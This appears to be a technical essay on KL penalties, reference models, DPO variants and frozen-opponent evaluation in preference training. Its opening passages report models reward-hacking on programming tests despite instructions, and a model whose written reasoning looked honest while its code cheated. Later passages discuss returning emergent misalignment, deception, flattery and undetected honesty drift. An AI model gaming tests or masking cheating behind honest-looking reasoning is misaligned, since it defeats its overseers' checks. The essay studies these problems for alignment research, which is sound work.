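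There is much less evidence that a penalty prevents broad misalignment in reinforcement learning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute on programming problems whose tests the models could cheat. The prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them. With KL coefficients of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, the models learned to cheat in most cases. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had an overall misalignment score of 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with the strongest one. These coefficients are smaller than the 0.1 used in the supervised experiment, but the values are not directly comparable because the penalty is weighed against a reward in reinforcement learning and against a prediction loss in supervised training.

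The penalty may also have made the cheating harder to notice for a reviewer who relied on the model's stated reasoning. In runs with a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the model more often worked towards an honest solution in its written reasoning and then wrote code that cheated when the penalty was higher. Golechha and colleagues suspect that this pattern is connected to lower rates of misalignment but have not established the link.

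### When the penalty stops

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment only while training includes it. Kaczér and colleagues reported that the broad misbehaviour returned after a little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues' explanation is that a model can fit the harmful examples with a smaller change to its weights by becoming generally misaligned than by becoming misaligned only on the narrow task. General misalignment is also the more stable solution.

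The form of the objective makes such a return likely. A penalised run settles where the pull of the data and the pull of the initial model balance:

gradient of the loss on the data = −β × gradient of the KL

If a developer then sets β to zero and continues training on the same examples, the right-hand side becomes zero, but the gradient on the left, which the penalty had only counterbalanced, remains. The next update therefore moves the model towards a closer fit to the harmful data.

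It is less certain how little training it takes to bring back suppressed behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once. Much of this effect depended on differences in length between the good and bad responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. How quickly suppressed behaviour returns could be just as sensitive to details of the data.

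A deployed model does not revert while its weights are fixed, but it can during later training, which is routine for models that developers update in rounds or that customers fine-tune. If the preference data from an early round favours flattery, a penalty may limit the flattery in that round, but a later round that reuses the data without the penalty can bring it out. Resetting the reference model has a similar but milder effect. A developer who relies on the penalty therefore has to keep it, with the same reference, in every later stage that uses the faulty data. The alternative is to find and remove that data, which requires a test that can reveal the fault.

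## Preference training when the reference model prefers the wrong answer

In the emergent-misalignment experiments, the initial model behaved better than the training data, so staying close to it mostly helped. In preference training, the initial model often behaves worse than the data, because developers collect preferences to correct things the supervised model gets wrong. The KL penalty still penalizes the policy for moving away from that model. When the supervised model strongly favours a bad answer, the penalty therefore works against the correction the developers wanted.

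### One coefficient for good and bad changes

Suppose a prompt has a good answer, which the reference model gives 1% of the time, and a bad one, which it gives 99% of the time. The reward model scores the good answer one point higher, so about 73% of annotators would pick it. The exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies the good answer's odds by exp(1/β):

new odds = (1/99) × exp(1/β)

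With β at 1, the trained policy gives the good answer about 2.7% of the time. Reaching 50% requires lowering β to about 0.22, and reaching 90% requires lowering it to about 0.15.

The same coefficient applies to every other prompt. Suppose that on a second prompt the reward model overrates one response by a point and scores all other responses equally, and that the reference model produces the overrated response once in 10,000 attempts.

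| β | Odds multiplied by | Good answer (1% under the reference) | Overrated response (0.01% under the reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.07% |
| 0.218 | 98 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.147 | 900 | 90% | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.6% | 69% |

A penalty weak enough to correct the model on the first prompt makes the overrated response on the second more than 800 times as likely. The developer can't avoid this by choosing β more carefully, because the penalty measures only the size of a change. On a prompt with two possible answers, a policy that raises the probability of one from 1% to 90% has a KL divergence of 3.8 nats from the reference, whether that answer is good or bad.

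A larger gap in reward would correct the first prompt without weakening the penalty, but at β = 1 the gap would have to be 6.8 points, which corresponds to 99.9% of annotators picking the good answer. Improving the reference is more practical. If further supervised training raised the good answer's probability to 10%, multiplying its odds by 81 would bring it to 90%. The developer could then set β at 0.23, and the overrated response would stay below 1%. Resetting the reference during training doesn't offer the same advantage, since in theory it has the same effect as lowering β.

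Real training usually stops before reaching the exact solution, and what the policy learns from other prompts may improve its answer to this one. But when the reference model is badly wrong about something, the developer still has to choose between leaving the error in place and weakening the penalty on every prompt.

### A learning signal that fades too early

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can run into this problem well before training ends. For each pair of responses, a model has a margin:

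margin = log probability of the chosen response − log probability of the rejected response

A model's margin on a pair is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so it is negative when the rejected response is more probable. DPO weights each pair by 1 / (1 + exp(β × (policy margin − reference margin))). For a fixed β, this weight depends only on how far the policy margin has risen above the reference margin, not on whether the chosen response is now more probable under the policy.

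Suppose the reference margin is −5, which makes the rejected response about 148 times as likely as the chosen one. After some training, the policy's margin is −1, so the policy still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as likely. With β at 1, the pair's weight is already down to 0.018, and training on the pair barely changes the policy. With β at 0.1, the weight is still 0.40. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this fading of the weight "premature satisfaction" and call a pair pessimistic if its reference margin is negative.

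DPO is often run with a β of 0.1 or 0.01, which reduces the effect of a given margin, but real margins are much larger than 5 because a response's log probability is a sum over all its tokens. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the reference margins of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on a preference dataset and found a standard deviation of about 47. If the reference margin is −50 and the policy's is −10, the weight at β = 0.1 is again 0.018.

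A better reference model helps only partly. Yuan and colleagues calculated margins for three versions of Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. The strongest version, which had already been through preference training, had negative margins less often than the base and supervised versions, but still on about 45% of the pairs. This figure probably overstates how often the model favours the worse answer. Longer responses have lower total probabilities, and the calculation did not correct for length, so a margin can be negative just because the chosen response is longer.

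### Ignoring the reference where it disagrees

Yuan and colleagues propose a small change to DPO, which they call HyPO. It replaces any negative reference margin with zero:

policy margin − max(0, reference margin)

HyPO is identical to DPO when the reference model already prefers the chosen response. Otherwise, HyPO treats the reference as neutral, so the pair's weight stays above 0.5 until the policy prefers the chosen response. The table shows the weights for a pair with a reference margin of −5.

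| Policy margin | DPO, β = 1 | HyPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | HyPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| −3 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| −1 | 0.018 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

To test the change by itself, Yuan and colleagues trained the same supervised Llama 3 model with both methods, using identical settings. On held-out pairs, the DPO policy gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one 55.9% of the time, and the HyPO policy did so 60.4% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate against a version of GPT-4 was 24.3% for DPO and 28.8% for HyPO. When GPT-4 compared the two policies' responses directly, it chose HyPO's 55.9% of the time. Training time differed by about 1%.

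The paper's main result is an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across two model families. This version of HyPO also used a reference model that had already been through preference training, and it required every pair to reach an additional margin of 10. On Llama 3, much of the gain came from the better reference. Average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little, though accuracy on school mathematics was lower than with DPO for three of the four models.

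The like-for-like comparison used a β of 0.01. At that value, the DPO weight falls slowly, even with large margins. With a reference margin of −50 and a policy margin of −10, the weight is 0.40 for DPO and 0.52 for HyPO. So the improvement may come more from giving the pessimistic pairs somewhat more weight throughout than from restoring a signal that had vanished.

HyPO also assumes that the label is right whenever it conflicts with the reference. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO could amplify the error when the label is wrong and the reference is right. This is a serious problem for a developer who relies on the reference to limit drift. Suppose annotators choose a flattering answer over a plain one, and the reference strongly favours the plain one. DPO's training signal fades while the plain answer is still more likely, whereas HyPO keeps pushing until the flattering answer overtakes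 it. Whether the label or the reference is wrong, the data show a chosen response that the reference makes unlikely, so no rule based on the margin alone can correct the reference's errors and also preserve its correct preferences.

### Where DPO and penalised reinforcement learning part ways

*Direct Preference Optimization* derived its loss from the penalised objective, and developers often treat the two methods as equivalent. Yang and colleagues argue that the equivalence is conditional on the quality of the reference. They start from the exact solution, which implies that the best policy under the penalty has a margin of

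reference margin + (reward gap / β)

In the opening example, the reference margin is −4.6 and the reward gap is 1. With β at 1, the best policy's margin is −3.6, so it still prefers the bad answer. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO is equivalent to penalised reinforcement learning only if the best policy's margin is positive for every pair in the data. Otherwise, they say, reinforcement learning reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty, while DPO keeps pushing the policy to increase its advantage over the reference.

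The proof is less convincing than the formula. It shows that raising the policy's margin beyond the reinforcement-learning solution lowers the DPO loss, but the same step would work with a good reference. Whether the loss has a minimum at that solution depends on whether the data record disagreement among annotators, not on the quality of the reference. If 73% of the labels for a pair favour one answer and 27% the other, the DPO loss is lowest exactly at the penalised reinforcement-learning solution. If the data contain only a single label for the pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

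The formula shows that a sufficiently bad reference can leave a policy trained with either method preferring the rejected answer. Yang and colleagues think this failure is easier to diagnose in reinforcement learning, where a developer can examine the trade-off and adjust β or the reward model. In DPO, the loss falls as expected even when the failure occurs, but a developer could detect it by logging the policy's own margins alongside the loss.

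With β at 0.1, the best policy under the penalty would prefer the rejected response on 45.5% of the pairs in the dataset. The average reward gap divided by β was 0.20, while the reference margins had a standard deviation of 47, so for almost every pair the reference model alone determined which response the best policy preferred.

To test the effect of a worse reference, the team deliberately damaged the Llama 3 chat model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then ran preference training on the rest, using the damaged model as both the starting policy and the reference. They compared DPO with their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which requires each pair to reach an additional margin that is larger when the reference gives the two responses low probabilities. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, with GPT-4.1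 as the judge.

| Data used to damage the reference | Pairs with a negative reference margin | DPO win rate | CPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.1% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

With an undamaged reference and an older judge, CPO led DPO by only 1.5 percentage points, so correcting for the reference seems to matter more when the reference is worse. The damage still lowered CPO's score substantially, from 34.0% with an undamaged reference and the same judge. The paper gives no such figure for DPO, so we can't tell how much the damage lowered DPO's score. Greater damage also left fewer clean pairs for training.

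During these runs, the team tracked the share of pairs on which the policy had improved on the reference but still preferred the rejected response. The share rose early in training under both methods. It then fell quickly under CPO, while under DPO the policy remained just short of preferring the chosen response on many pairs.

On the undamaged model, Yang and colleagues also tried replacing negative reference margins with zero, which is essentially the HyPO rule. This scored 23.9%, about ten points below CPO. There is no DPO score from the same judge, so the result doesn't contradict Yuan's finding that the rule improves on DPO. Like HyPO, CPO enforces the labels more strongly, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge can amplify the labels' biases. They suggest a smaller additional margin when developers are less confident in the data.

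### Staying close to a model that imitates trusted people

A reference model can also fail without preferring a bad answer. It learns from examples written by people the developers trust, and the penalty is meant to limit the policy to what those people would do. But the penalty keeps the policy close to an imitation of them, which may allow actions they would rule out. Cohen and colleagues (2024) develop this objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* for an ideal imitator that uses Bayesian inference.

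Such an imitator considers many hypotheses about how the trusted person behaves and weights each by how well it fits the examples. In an unfamiliar situation, the examples may not show which hypothesis is right. Suppose the imitator gives a weight of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that the person would deceive the user in this situation. The imitator's probability for any sequence of actions is then at least a thousandth of the probability under that hypothesis. If a policy behaves exactly as the hypothesis predicts, its KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, over the whole sequence, however long the deception lasts. If the real person would never deceive anyone, the policy's KL divergence from that person is infinite.

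A small KL divergence from the imitator doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence from the person it imitates. Cohen and colleagues describe the rule the penalty enforces as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". They would replace it with "Don't do anything I might never do" by using a more pessimistic imitator as the reference.

The pessimistic imitator keeps only the hypotheses that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose there are two plausible hypotheses about an answer:

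| | Weight | Plain answer | Flattering answer | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 90% | 99% | 1% | – |
| Hypothesis B | 10% | 60% | 40% | – |
| Ordinary imitator | – | 95.1% | 4.9% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | – | 60% | 1% | 39% |

The pessimistic probabilities for the two answers add up to 61%, and the model asks a person for help the remaining 39% of the time. A policy that always flatters would be 3.0 nats from the ordinary imitator and 4.6 nats from the pessimistic one. If hypothesis A ruled out flattery, the distance from the pessimistic imitator would be infinite. As long as one of the plausible hypotheses correctly describes the person's behaviour, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so the penalty is at least as strict as one measured from the person directly.

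This strictness is also the main drawback. If the plausible hypotheses disagree enough, every action may have a probability close to zero, and no policy can stay near the reference. Human help may also be needed indefinitely. Cohen and colleagues still argue that developers should use the penalty this way if they have to learn an approximation of the policy they trust.

A supervised language model is at best a rough approximation to a Bayesian imitator, so the theorem doesn't establish that deployed assistants fail this way. Still, we can't assume that fine-tuning on good examples removes the weakness it identifies, because those examples may never cover the unusual situations in which the policy finds high reward.

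### Preferences that a minority holds

People can disagree about which answer is better without anyone being wrong, and a policy trained with a KL penalty may not reflect that disagreement. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that the penalty is the cause. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the trained policy reflects almost none of a minority's preferences.

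Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that an annotator picks A over B are exp(A's reward minus B's reward). Substituting this into the exact solution gives

policy's odds = reference's odds × (annotators' odds)^(1/β)

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, which gives odds of 1.5. If the reference gives A and B equal probability and β is 1, the policy writes A 60% of the time, matching the annotators. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the odds to 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the policy writes A 98% of the time. A lopsided reference can distort the result even at β = 1. If the reference writes A 90% of the time, the trained policy writes A 93% of the time.

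Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards the policy for giving each response a low probability. On average, this amounts to an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, and the best policy then reproduces the annotators' proportions exactly. The solution no longer depends on the reference model, so it loses any protection the reference provided. The danger is that the policy may write gibberish, as it did in the 2019 experiment with an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues use a modified version for natural language and report that, on their own metric, it aligns models of 1.3 and 7 billion parameters with human preferences 29–41% better than standard training.

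The bias can also favour the minority. If the reference produces A only 20% of the time, a policy trained at β = 1 produces it 27% of the time, although most annotators prefer it. The penalty pulls the policy towards whichever answer the reference produces more often, while a small β shifts it towards the majority's answer. A fixed reference can therefore preserve a minority's preferred answer through many rounds if the initial model produced that answer often enough.

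Matching the annotators is also the wrong aim when one answer is correct. In the opening example, 27% of annotators pick the bad answer. If they are mistaken about a fact, a policy that matched the overall split would repeat their mistake about a quarter of the time. The comparisons alone don't show whether a minority has different tastes or is making an error, so the developer has to decide which it is for each prompt.

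### Starting from a good or a damaged checkpoint

Yang's damaged reference models had been trained on rejected answers. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked with a model that had degraded on its own during reinforcement learning. The task was mathematical reasoning, where a program checks the final answer, so the results apply only indirectly to preference training.

When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained without a KL penalty, its reward on the training problems kept rising, but its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, peaked around step 140 and then fell. Although the reward was accurate, the policy had settled on ways of solving the training problems that did not carry over to new ones.

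The team restarted training from the peak checkpoint and added a penalty for diverging from it. Coefficients of 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline. A coefficient of 1 prevented it but also stopped further improvement. Larger coefficients sharply reduced the usual KL, which is averaged over the policy's responses, but had much less effect on the KL averaged over the reference's responses. The policy was still losing some of the checkpoint's ways of solving problems. When the team used the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated quickly.

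ARMOR replaces the penalty with examples. For each problem, the trainer adds one correct solution written by the reference model to the policy's own attempts. It also changes the objective to evaluate a mixture of the policy and the reference, which allows larger updates where the reference gives an answer high probability. It resets the reference at intervals. With 200 more steps of training from the peak, average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 45.8%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 45.6% to 54.3% after 220 steps.

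The team then compared two runs, one started from the peak at step 140 and the other from step 200, after the decline. Both reset the reference every 160 steps. Accuracy improved in both, so the method could recover from a degraded starting point, but the run started from the peak reached a markedly higher maximum. Because each checkpoint served as both the starting policy and the first reference, the experiment doesn't show which role mattered more. Pairing the step-140 policy with the step-200 reference, or the reverse, would have separated the two effects.

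Part of the recovery may depend on the answer checker. ARMOR takes only correct solutions from the reference, and Huang, Wu and colleagues found that including incorrect ones made training less stable. Even a damaged checkpoint solves some problems, and the checker keeps only those solutions. The KL penalty has no such filter, so it ties the policy to everything the reference does. In preference training, the nearest equivalent would be to keep only the reference's responses that people or a reward model rate as good, but any rating errors would enter the baseline.

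## Comparing successive versions with a frozen opponent

Developers can compare each new version with a frozen opponent instead of restraining training with a KL penalty. The opponent is often an earlier checkpoint, but it can also be another company's model if that model doesn't change. Meta's Llama 2-Chat, from 2023, is a well-documented early example. Meta compared versions with both a fixed opponent and their predecessors, and one version lost a skill.

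### A lost skill in Llama 2-Chat

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions of a model trained on human preferences. Meta collected more than 1.4 million annotators' choices between pairs of responses, in weekly batches, and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The team fine-tuned each early version on the highest-scoring of several answers that the previous version wrote to each prompt, so version 3 was trained only on answers from version 2. The models kept improving overall, but when the researchers read version 3's outputs, they noticed that it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. They then began including the best answers from all earlier versions. They report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but give no figures.

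The training samples probably carried the loss of rhyming ability from one version to the next. Touvron and colleagues mention in passing that each new version started from the base model, so version 3 would not have inherited damaged weights. Restarting from the initial model, the most robust option in Wolf's experiment, would not have been enough here. If few of version 2's winning answers rhymed well, version 3 had few good examples to learn from, and a version trained only on version 3's answers would have had even fewer.

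Adding older answers puts a fixed baseline into the data, because version 1's poems stay the same however later versions write. But the reward model's scores still determine which answers are kept, so a skill they don't measure could disappear anyway. The paper describes a KL penalty only for PPO, and the team added PPO after version 4, so version 3 apparently had no penalty to slow the loss of skills.

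### ChatGPT as the fixed opponent

Touvron and colleagues charted how often each version of Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts, once with Meta's own reward models as judges and once with GPT-4. Llama 2-Chat outperformed ChatGPT on both measures after version 3, according to the reward models. Its lead was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the comparisons. The team considered GPT-4 more neutral because they had trained Llama 2-Chat to score well on the reward models.

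Human raters found the largest Llama 2-Chat model and ChatGPT closer in quality than they appear in the charts. The human comparison used about 4,000 helpfulness prompts and a single dated snapshot of ChatGPT. Raters preferred Llama 2-Chat 36% of the time and called 31.5% of the comparisons ties, which gives it a win rate of about 53% when ties are excluded. The prompts differed from those in the charts, so the change of judges may not explain the whole difference.

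The loss of rhyme could easily go unnoticed in a chart of average win rates. Suppose six of the 584 helpfulness prompts asked for rhyming verse. If the model won three of those six comparisons before an update and lost all six after it, its overall win rate would fall by only half a percentage point. A small improvement on other prompts would hide that drop.

Meta also compared each new version with its predecessor. Both models wrote answers for the next round of annotation, so the annotators' choices showed whether the new one had regressed. This took almost no extra work, because the annotators were already comparing answers. But such judgements are hard to make. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs when they thought one answer was significantly better, but on only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Human raters also tended to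 agree with each other less when two models were evenly matched, as successive versions often are.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose each version of an assistant is slightly less honest than the last. When judges compare the two for honesty, the new version wins 48% of the time and its predecessor 52%. With 500 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 4.4 percentage points

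A result of 48% is therefore compatible with no change at all, and the developers approve the update.

The Bradley-Terry model, which reward models use to score single responses, can also be applied to whole models to show how such losses can accumulate. It gives each version a strength, and differences in strength add up from one version to the next, so the odds of winning multiply. A version that wins 48% of comparisons with its predecessor has odds of 48/52, or 0.923. After ten such updates, the odds of beating the first version are 0.923 to the tenth power, or 0.45, so the tenth successor wins about 31% of those comparisons.

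Suppose the developers keep the first version as a frozen opponent and investigate any result below 45.6%, more than 4.4 points under an even split. The table shows how likely they are to investigate.

| Updates since the first version | Expected win rate against predecessor | Expected win rate against first version | Chance that 500 comparisons with the first version give less than 45.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
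| 1 | 48% | 48.0% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 46.0% | 43% |
| 3 | 48% | 44.0% | 76% |
| 5 | 48% | 40.1% | 99% |
| 10 | 48% | 31.0% | nearly 100% |

When each version is compared with its predecessor, the chance of an alarm stays at 14% in every round. The chance of at least one alarm over ten rounds is about 80%, so the drift could still attract attention. But the developers would probably see only one or two bad results among many ordinary ones. If they repeated a failed test, the new result would most likely be acceptable, and they could reasonably attribute the first one to chance.

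Anyone who keeps the results of the ten comparisons with predecessors can estimate the total drift by multiplying the odds, but the errors also accumulate. With all 5,000 comparisons, the 95% range for the tenth successor's win rate against the first version would run from about 21% to 44%. Just 500 direct comparisons would narrow it to about 27% to 35%. An 80% chance of detecting a two-point loss in a single round would require about 4,900 comparisons. A frozen opponent makes drift easier to detect because the gap grows with each round while the margin of error stays about the same.

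The calculation assumes that the losses compound, but whether they do depends on which prompts they affect. Suppose 4% of the honesty prompts concern medical treatment. If the new version loses on all of these and wins on half of the others, its win rate is 48%. Further updates could make the medical answers much worse without changing the win rate against the first version, because the model already loses every medical comparison. If each update instead damaged the answers to a different 4% of the prompts, the tenth successor would always lose on 40% of them, and its win rate would be 30%.

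A frozen opponent is much better at revealing drift that spreads across subjects than drift that deepens in one. Developers can look for the second kind by reporting results for each subject separately, but each subject then needs enough prompts to give a reliable result.

### Self-rewarding models against two opponents

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared successive versions with both a predecessor and a fixed baseline. They started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In each round, the model wrote and scored four responses to each prompt, and the team used direct preference optimisation to train it to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest. The first version, M1, had only supervised training. M2 and M3 each had another round of training on the previous version's judgements.

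The fixed baseline was a supervised model not trained to act as a judge. It performed about as well as M1, which won 30.5% of their comparisons and lost 30.9%. GPT-4 compared each pair of models on 256 prompts, judging the responses in both orders. If its two verdicts disagreed, the comparison counted as a tie.

| Comparison | New version wins | Opponent wins | Ties | New version's share without ties |
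|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 against M1 | 55.5% | 11.7% | 32.8% | 83% |
| M2 against the fixed baseline | 49.2% | 14.5% | 36.3% | 77% |
| M3 against M2 | 47.7% | 12.5% | 39.8% | 79% |
| M3 against the fixed baseline | 62.5% | 9.8% | 27.7% | 86% |

M3 beat the fixed baseline more often than M2 did, so the gains accumulated, at least in GPT-4's judgement, but by less than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Excluding ties, M2's odds of beating the baseline were 3.4 to 1, and M3's odds of beating M2 were 3.8 to 1. Under the model, multiplying these gives M3 odds of about 13 to 1 of beating the baseline, or a win rate of 93%. Its win rate in GPT-4's verdicts was 86%.

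With so few prompts, some of this gap could be due to chance. Uneven progress could also explain it. On a separate test, the models improved in most categories but not in mathematics or logical reasoning. On prompts where two versions are equally good, their win rate stays near 50% however far apart they are on other prompts, so the results from successive rounds can overstate the total improvement.

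On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, the three versions won 9.9%, 15.4% and 20.4% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. Within each round, however, the team used a changing opponent to decide when to stop training. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, and Claude 2 compared each checkpoint's answers with those of the previous one. Under this rule, a run could deteriorate slowly without any checkpoint clearly losing to the one before it.

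Progress may also stop or reverse after a few rounds. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran a similar method for three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained on preferences. The model's length-corrected win rate against AlpacaEval's fixed opponent was 20.3% after the first round, 21.8% after the second and 16.9% after the third. The paper calls the drop a known problem and suggests that using new prompts in each round might reduce it.

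The same experiment on Zephyr-7b produced a slower decline, from 15.4% to 14.1% and then 14.0%. With 805 prompts, the margin of error on each figure is roughly 2.5 points. Even the total decline is too small to distinguish from noise, so comparison with a fixed opponent can't reveal drift until enough has accumulated.

### Preferences that run in a circle

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive, so a policy that beats B also beats everything B beats. An appendix to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which transitivity fails. Three policies each produce one of three numbers at random, and the higher number wins.

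| Policy | Possible numbers | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | B | C |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | C | A |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | A | B |

Every win in the table has a probability of 5/9, or about 56%. Suppose a developer starts with A and accepts any update that beats the current policy. The developer replaces A with C, then C with B. Each update beats the policy it replaces, but B loses to A, so replacing B with A would count as a third improvement. A developer who had kept A as a frozen opponent would have noticed the problem at the second update.

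But losing to an old checkpoint doesn't always mean that a model has become worse. All three policies in the example produce an average of 5, so scoring each answer on its own would show no difference between them. A frozen opponent can also give a misleading ranking. If the developer had kept B instead, A would have looked better than C, although C beats A.

Circles can arise even when every judge is consistent. Suppose three people rank a brief answer, a detailed one and a friendly one:

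| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friendly | Brief | Detailed |
| 2 | Detailed | Friendly | Brief |
| 3 | Brief | Detailed | Friendly |

Two of the three prefer brief to detailed, two prefer detailed to friendly, and two prefer friendly to brief. An assistant could therefore go from brief to friendly to detailed and back to brief, with a majority approving every change.

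Model judges are sometimes inconsistent too. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges on AlpacaEval prompts. In four groups of three models, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences formed a circle on 4–8% of the prompts, and the rate was highest when all three models were about equally good. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21–23%. A judge choosing by coin toss would produce a circle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of results are circular.

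These circles mostly disappeared when the team averaged over all prompts. When GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair of 20 models in both orders, the team found no circles between whole models. When it saw each pair in one random order, circles appeared but were rare. A complete circle is therefore an unlikely explanation when a new version clearly loses to an old checkpoint, provided the judge is good and sees both orders.

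The choice of opponent still affected the rankings. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models by their win rates against each model in turn, and only a fifth of the models kept the same position in every ranking. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, for example, GPT-4 Turbo had a 50% win rate against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had a 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model would then predict a 68% win rate for GPT-4 Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual rate was 72%. Such discrepancies matter most when models are similar in quality, because a few points can change their order.

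Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested newer judges on long answers to questions and found circular preferences in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are for preferences among individual answers, not whole models. They may also not be comparable with Xu's, because Jahan and colleagues treated some groups of three answers as untestable.

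Comparing every version with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry strengths to all the results reduces dependence on a single opponent. For the 20 models, this raised the length-corrected ranking's correlation with human preferences from 95.0% to 96.4%. Ten versions would require 45 comparisons between models, and an eleventh would add ten more. Xu and colleagues also describe a tournament that matches a new model with opponents of similar strength, which would need only four comparisons for the eleventh version.

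A developer with a full set of results can also check how well a single strength score for each version describes them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the log-odds that one response is preferred to another into a difference in strength and a circular remainder. In the example with three policies, the differences in strength are zero, so the log-odds consist entirely of the remainder. If a developer applied this split to saved versions of a model, a large remainder would be a reason not to treat a win over the previous version as progress.

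Munos and colleagues instead build the comparison into training. They train the policy to beat a mixture of its current and initial versions, aiming for a policy that no alternative beats more than half the time. In the three-policy example, choosing A, B and C equally often achieves this. Because the opponent includes the initial policy, training remains partly tied to a fixed baseline. The result still depends on the model that predicts people's preferences.

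### Errors in the judge

A judge with random errors makes differences between models look smaller. In the tests by Jahan and colleagues, the three model judges agreed with human preferences only 68–69% of the time. If a judge picks the more honest answer 69% of the time and errs at random, a true win rate of 48% would appear as 49.2%, and the tenth successor's 31% as 42.8%. With 500 comparisons, the developers would still have about a 90% chance of getting a result below 45.6% in the test against the first version.

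Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer are more dangerous. When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to favour longer answers, while Llama 4 Scout was closer to balanced. Suppose each version of the assistant writes slightly longer and slightly less honest answers than the last, and the judge's preference for length exactly offsets the loss of honesty. Each new version would win half its comparisons with its predecessor. It would also win half its comparisons with the first version, however many rounds had passed, because the advantage from length would grow as fast as the disadvantage from lost honesty.

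Training can exploit this preference. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation rapidly increased a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate and response length. By the third round, its responses averaged about 5,600 characters or tokens (the paper gives "5.6k" without a unit), nearly three times the length of GPT-4's, and included meaningless repetition. Correcting for length sharply lowered the win rate, to 12%. Penalising length during training prevented most of the increase in response length.

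The correction works because developers know about this error and can measure length. A judge's bias toward flattery or confident language is harder to separate from quality. Human judges may not solve this, since they may also choose a persuasive but wrong answer. Developers can use several judges with different weaknesses, as Meta did with its reward models, GPT-4 and human raters, but the judges may still share an error.

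### When the opponent is too weak

A frozen opponent becomes less useful as the models being tested improve. Suppose the opponent is the first version, and that one later version beats it 99% of the time and the next does so 98% of the time. With 500 comparisons, the margin of error on the second figure is about 1.2 points, so the difference could easily be noise. But if the difference is real, the odds of winning have fallen from 99:1 to 49:1, and under the Bradley-Terry model the newer version would beat its predecessor only about 33% of the time.

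Developers can add a newer frozen checkpoint when the win rate gets this high. They should keep the old one, because replacing it would turn the fixed baseline into a moving one. Using both roughly doubles the work of generating and judging answers, although they can save the old checkpoint's answers and reuse them for the same prompts. Reusing the prompts makes results comparable between rounds, but any behavior the prompts don't cover goes untested in every round.

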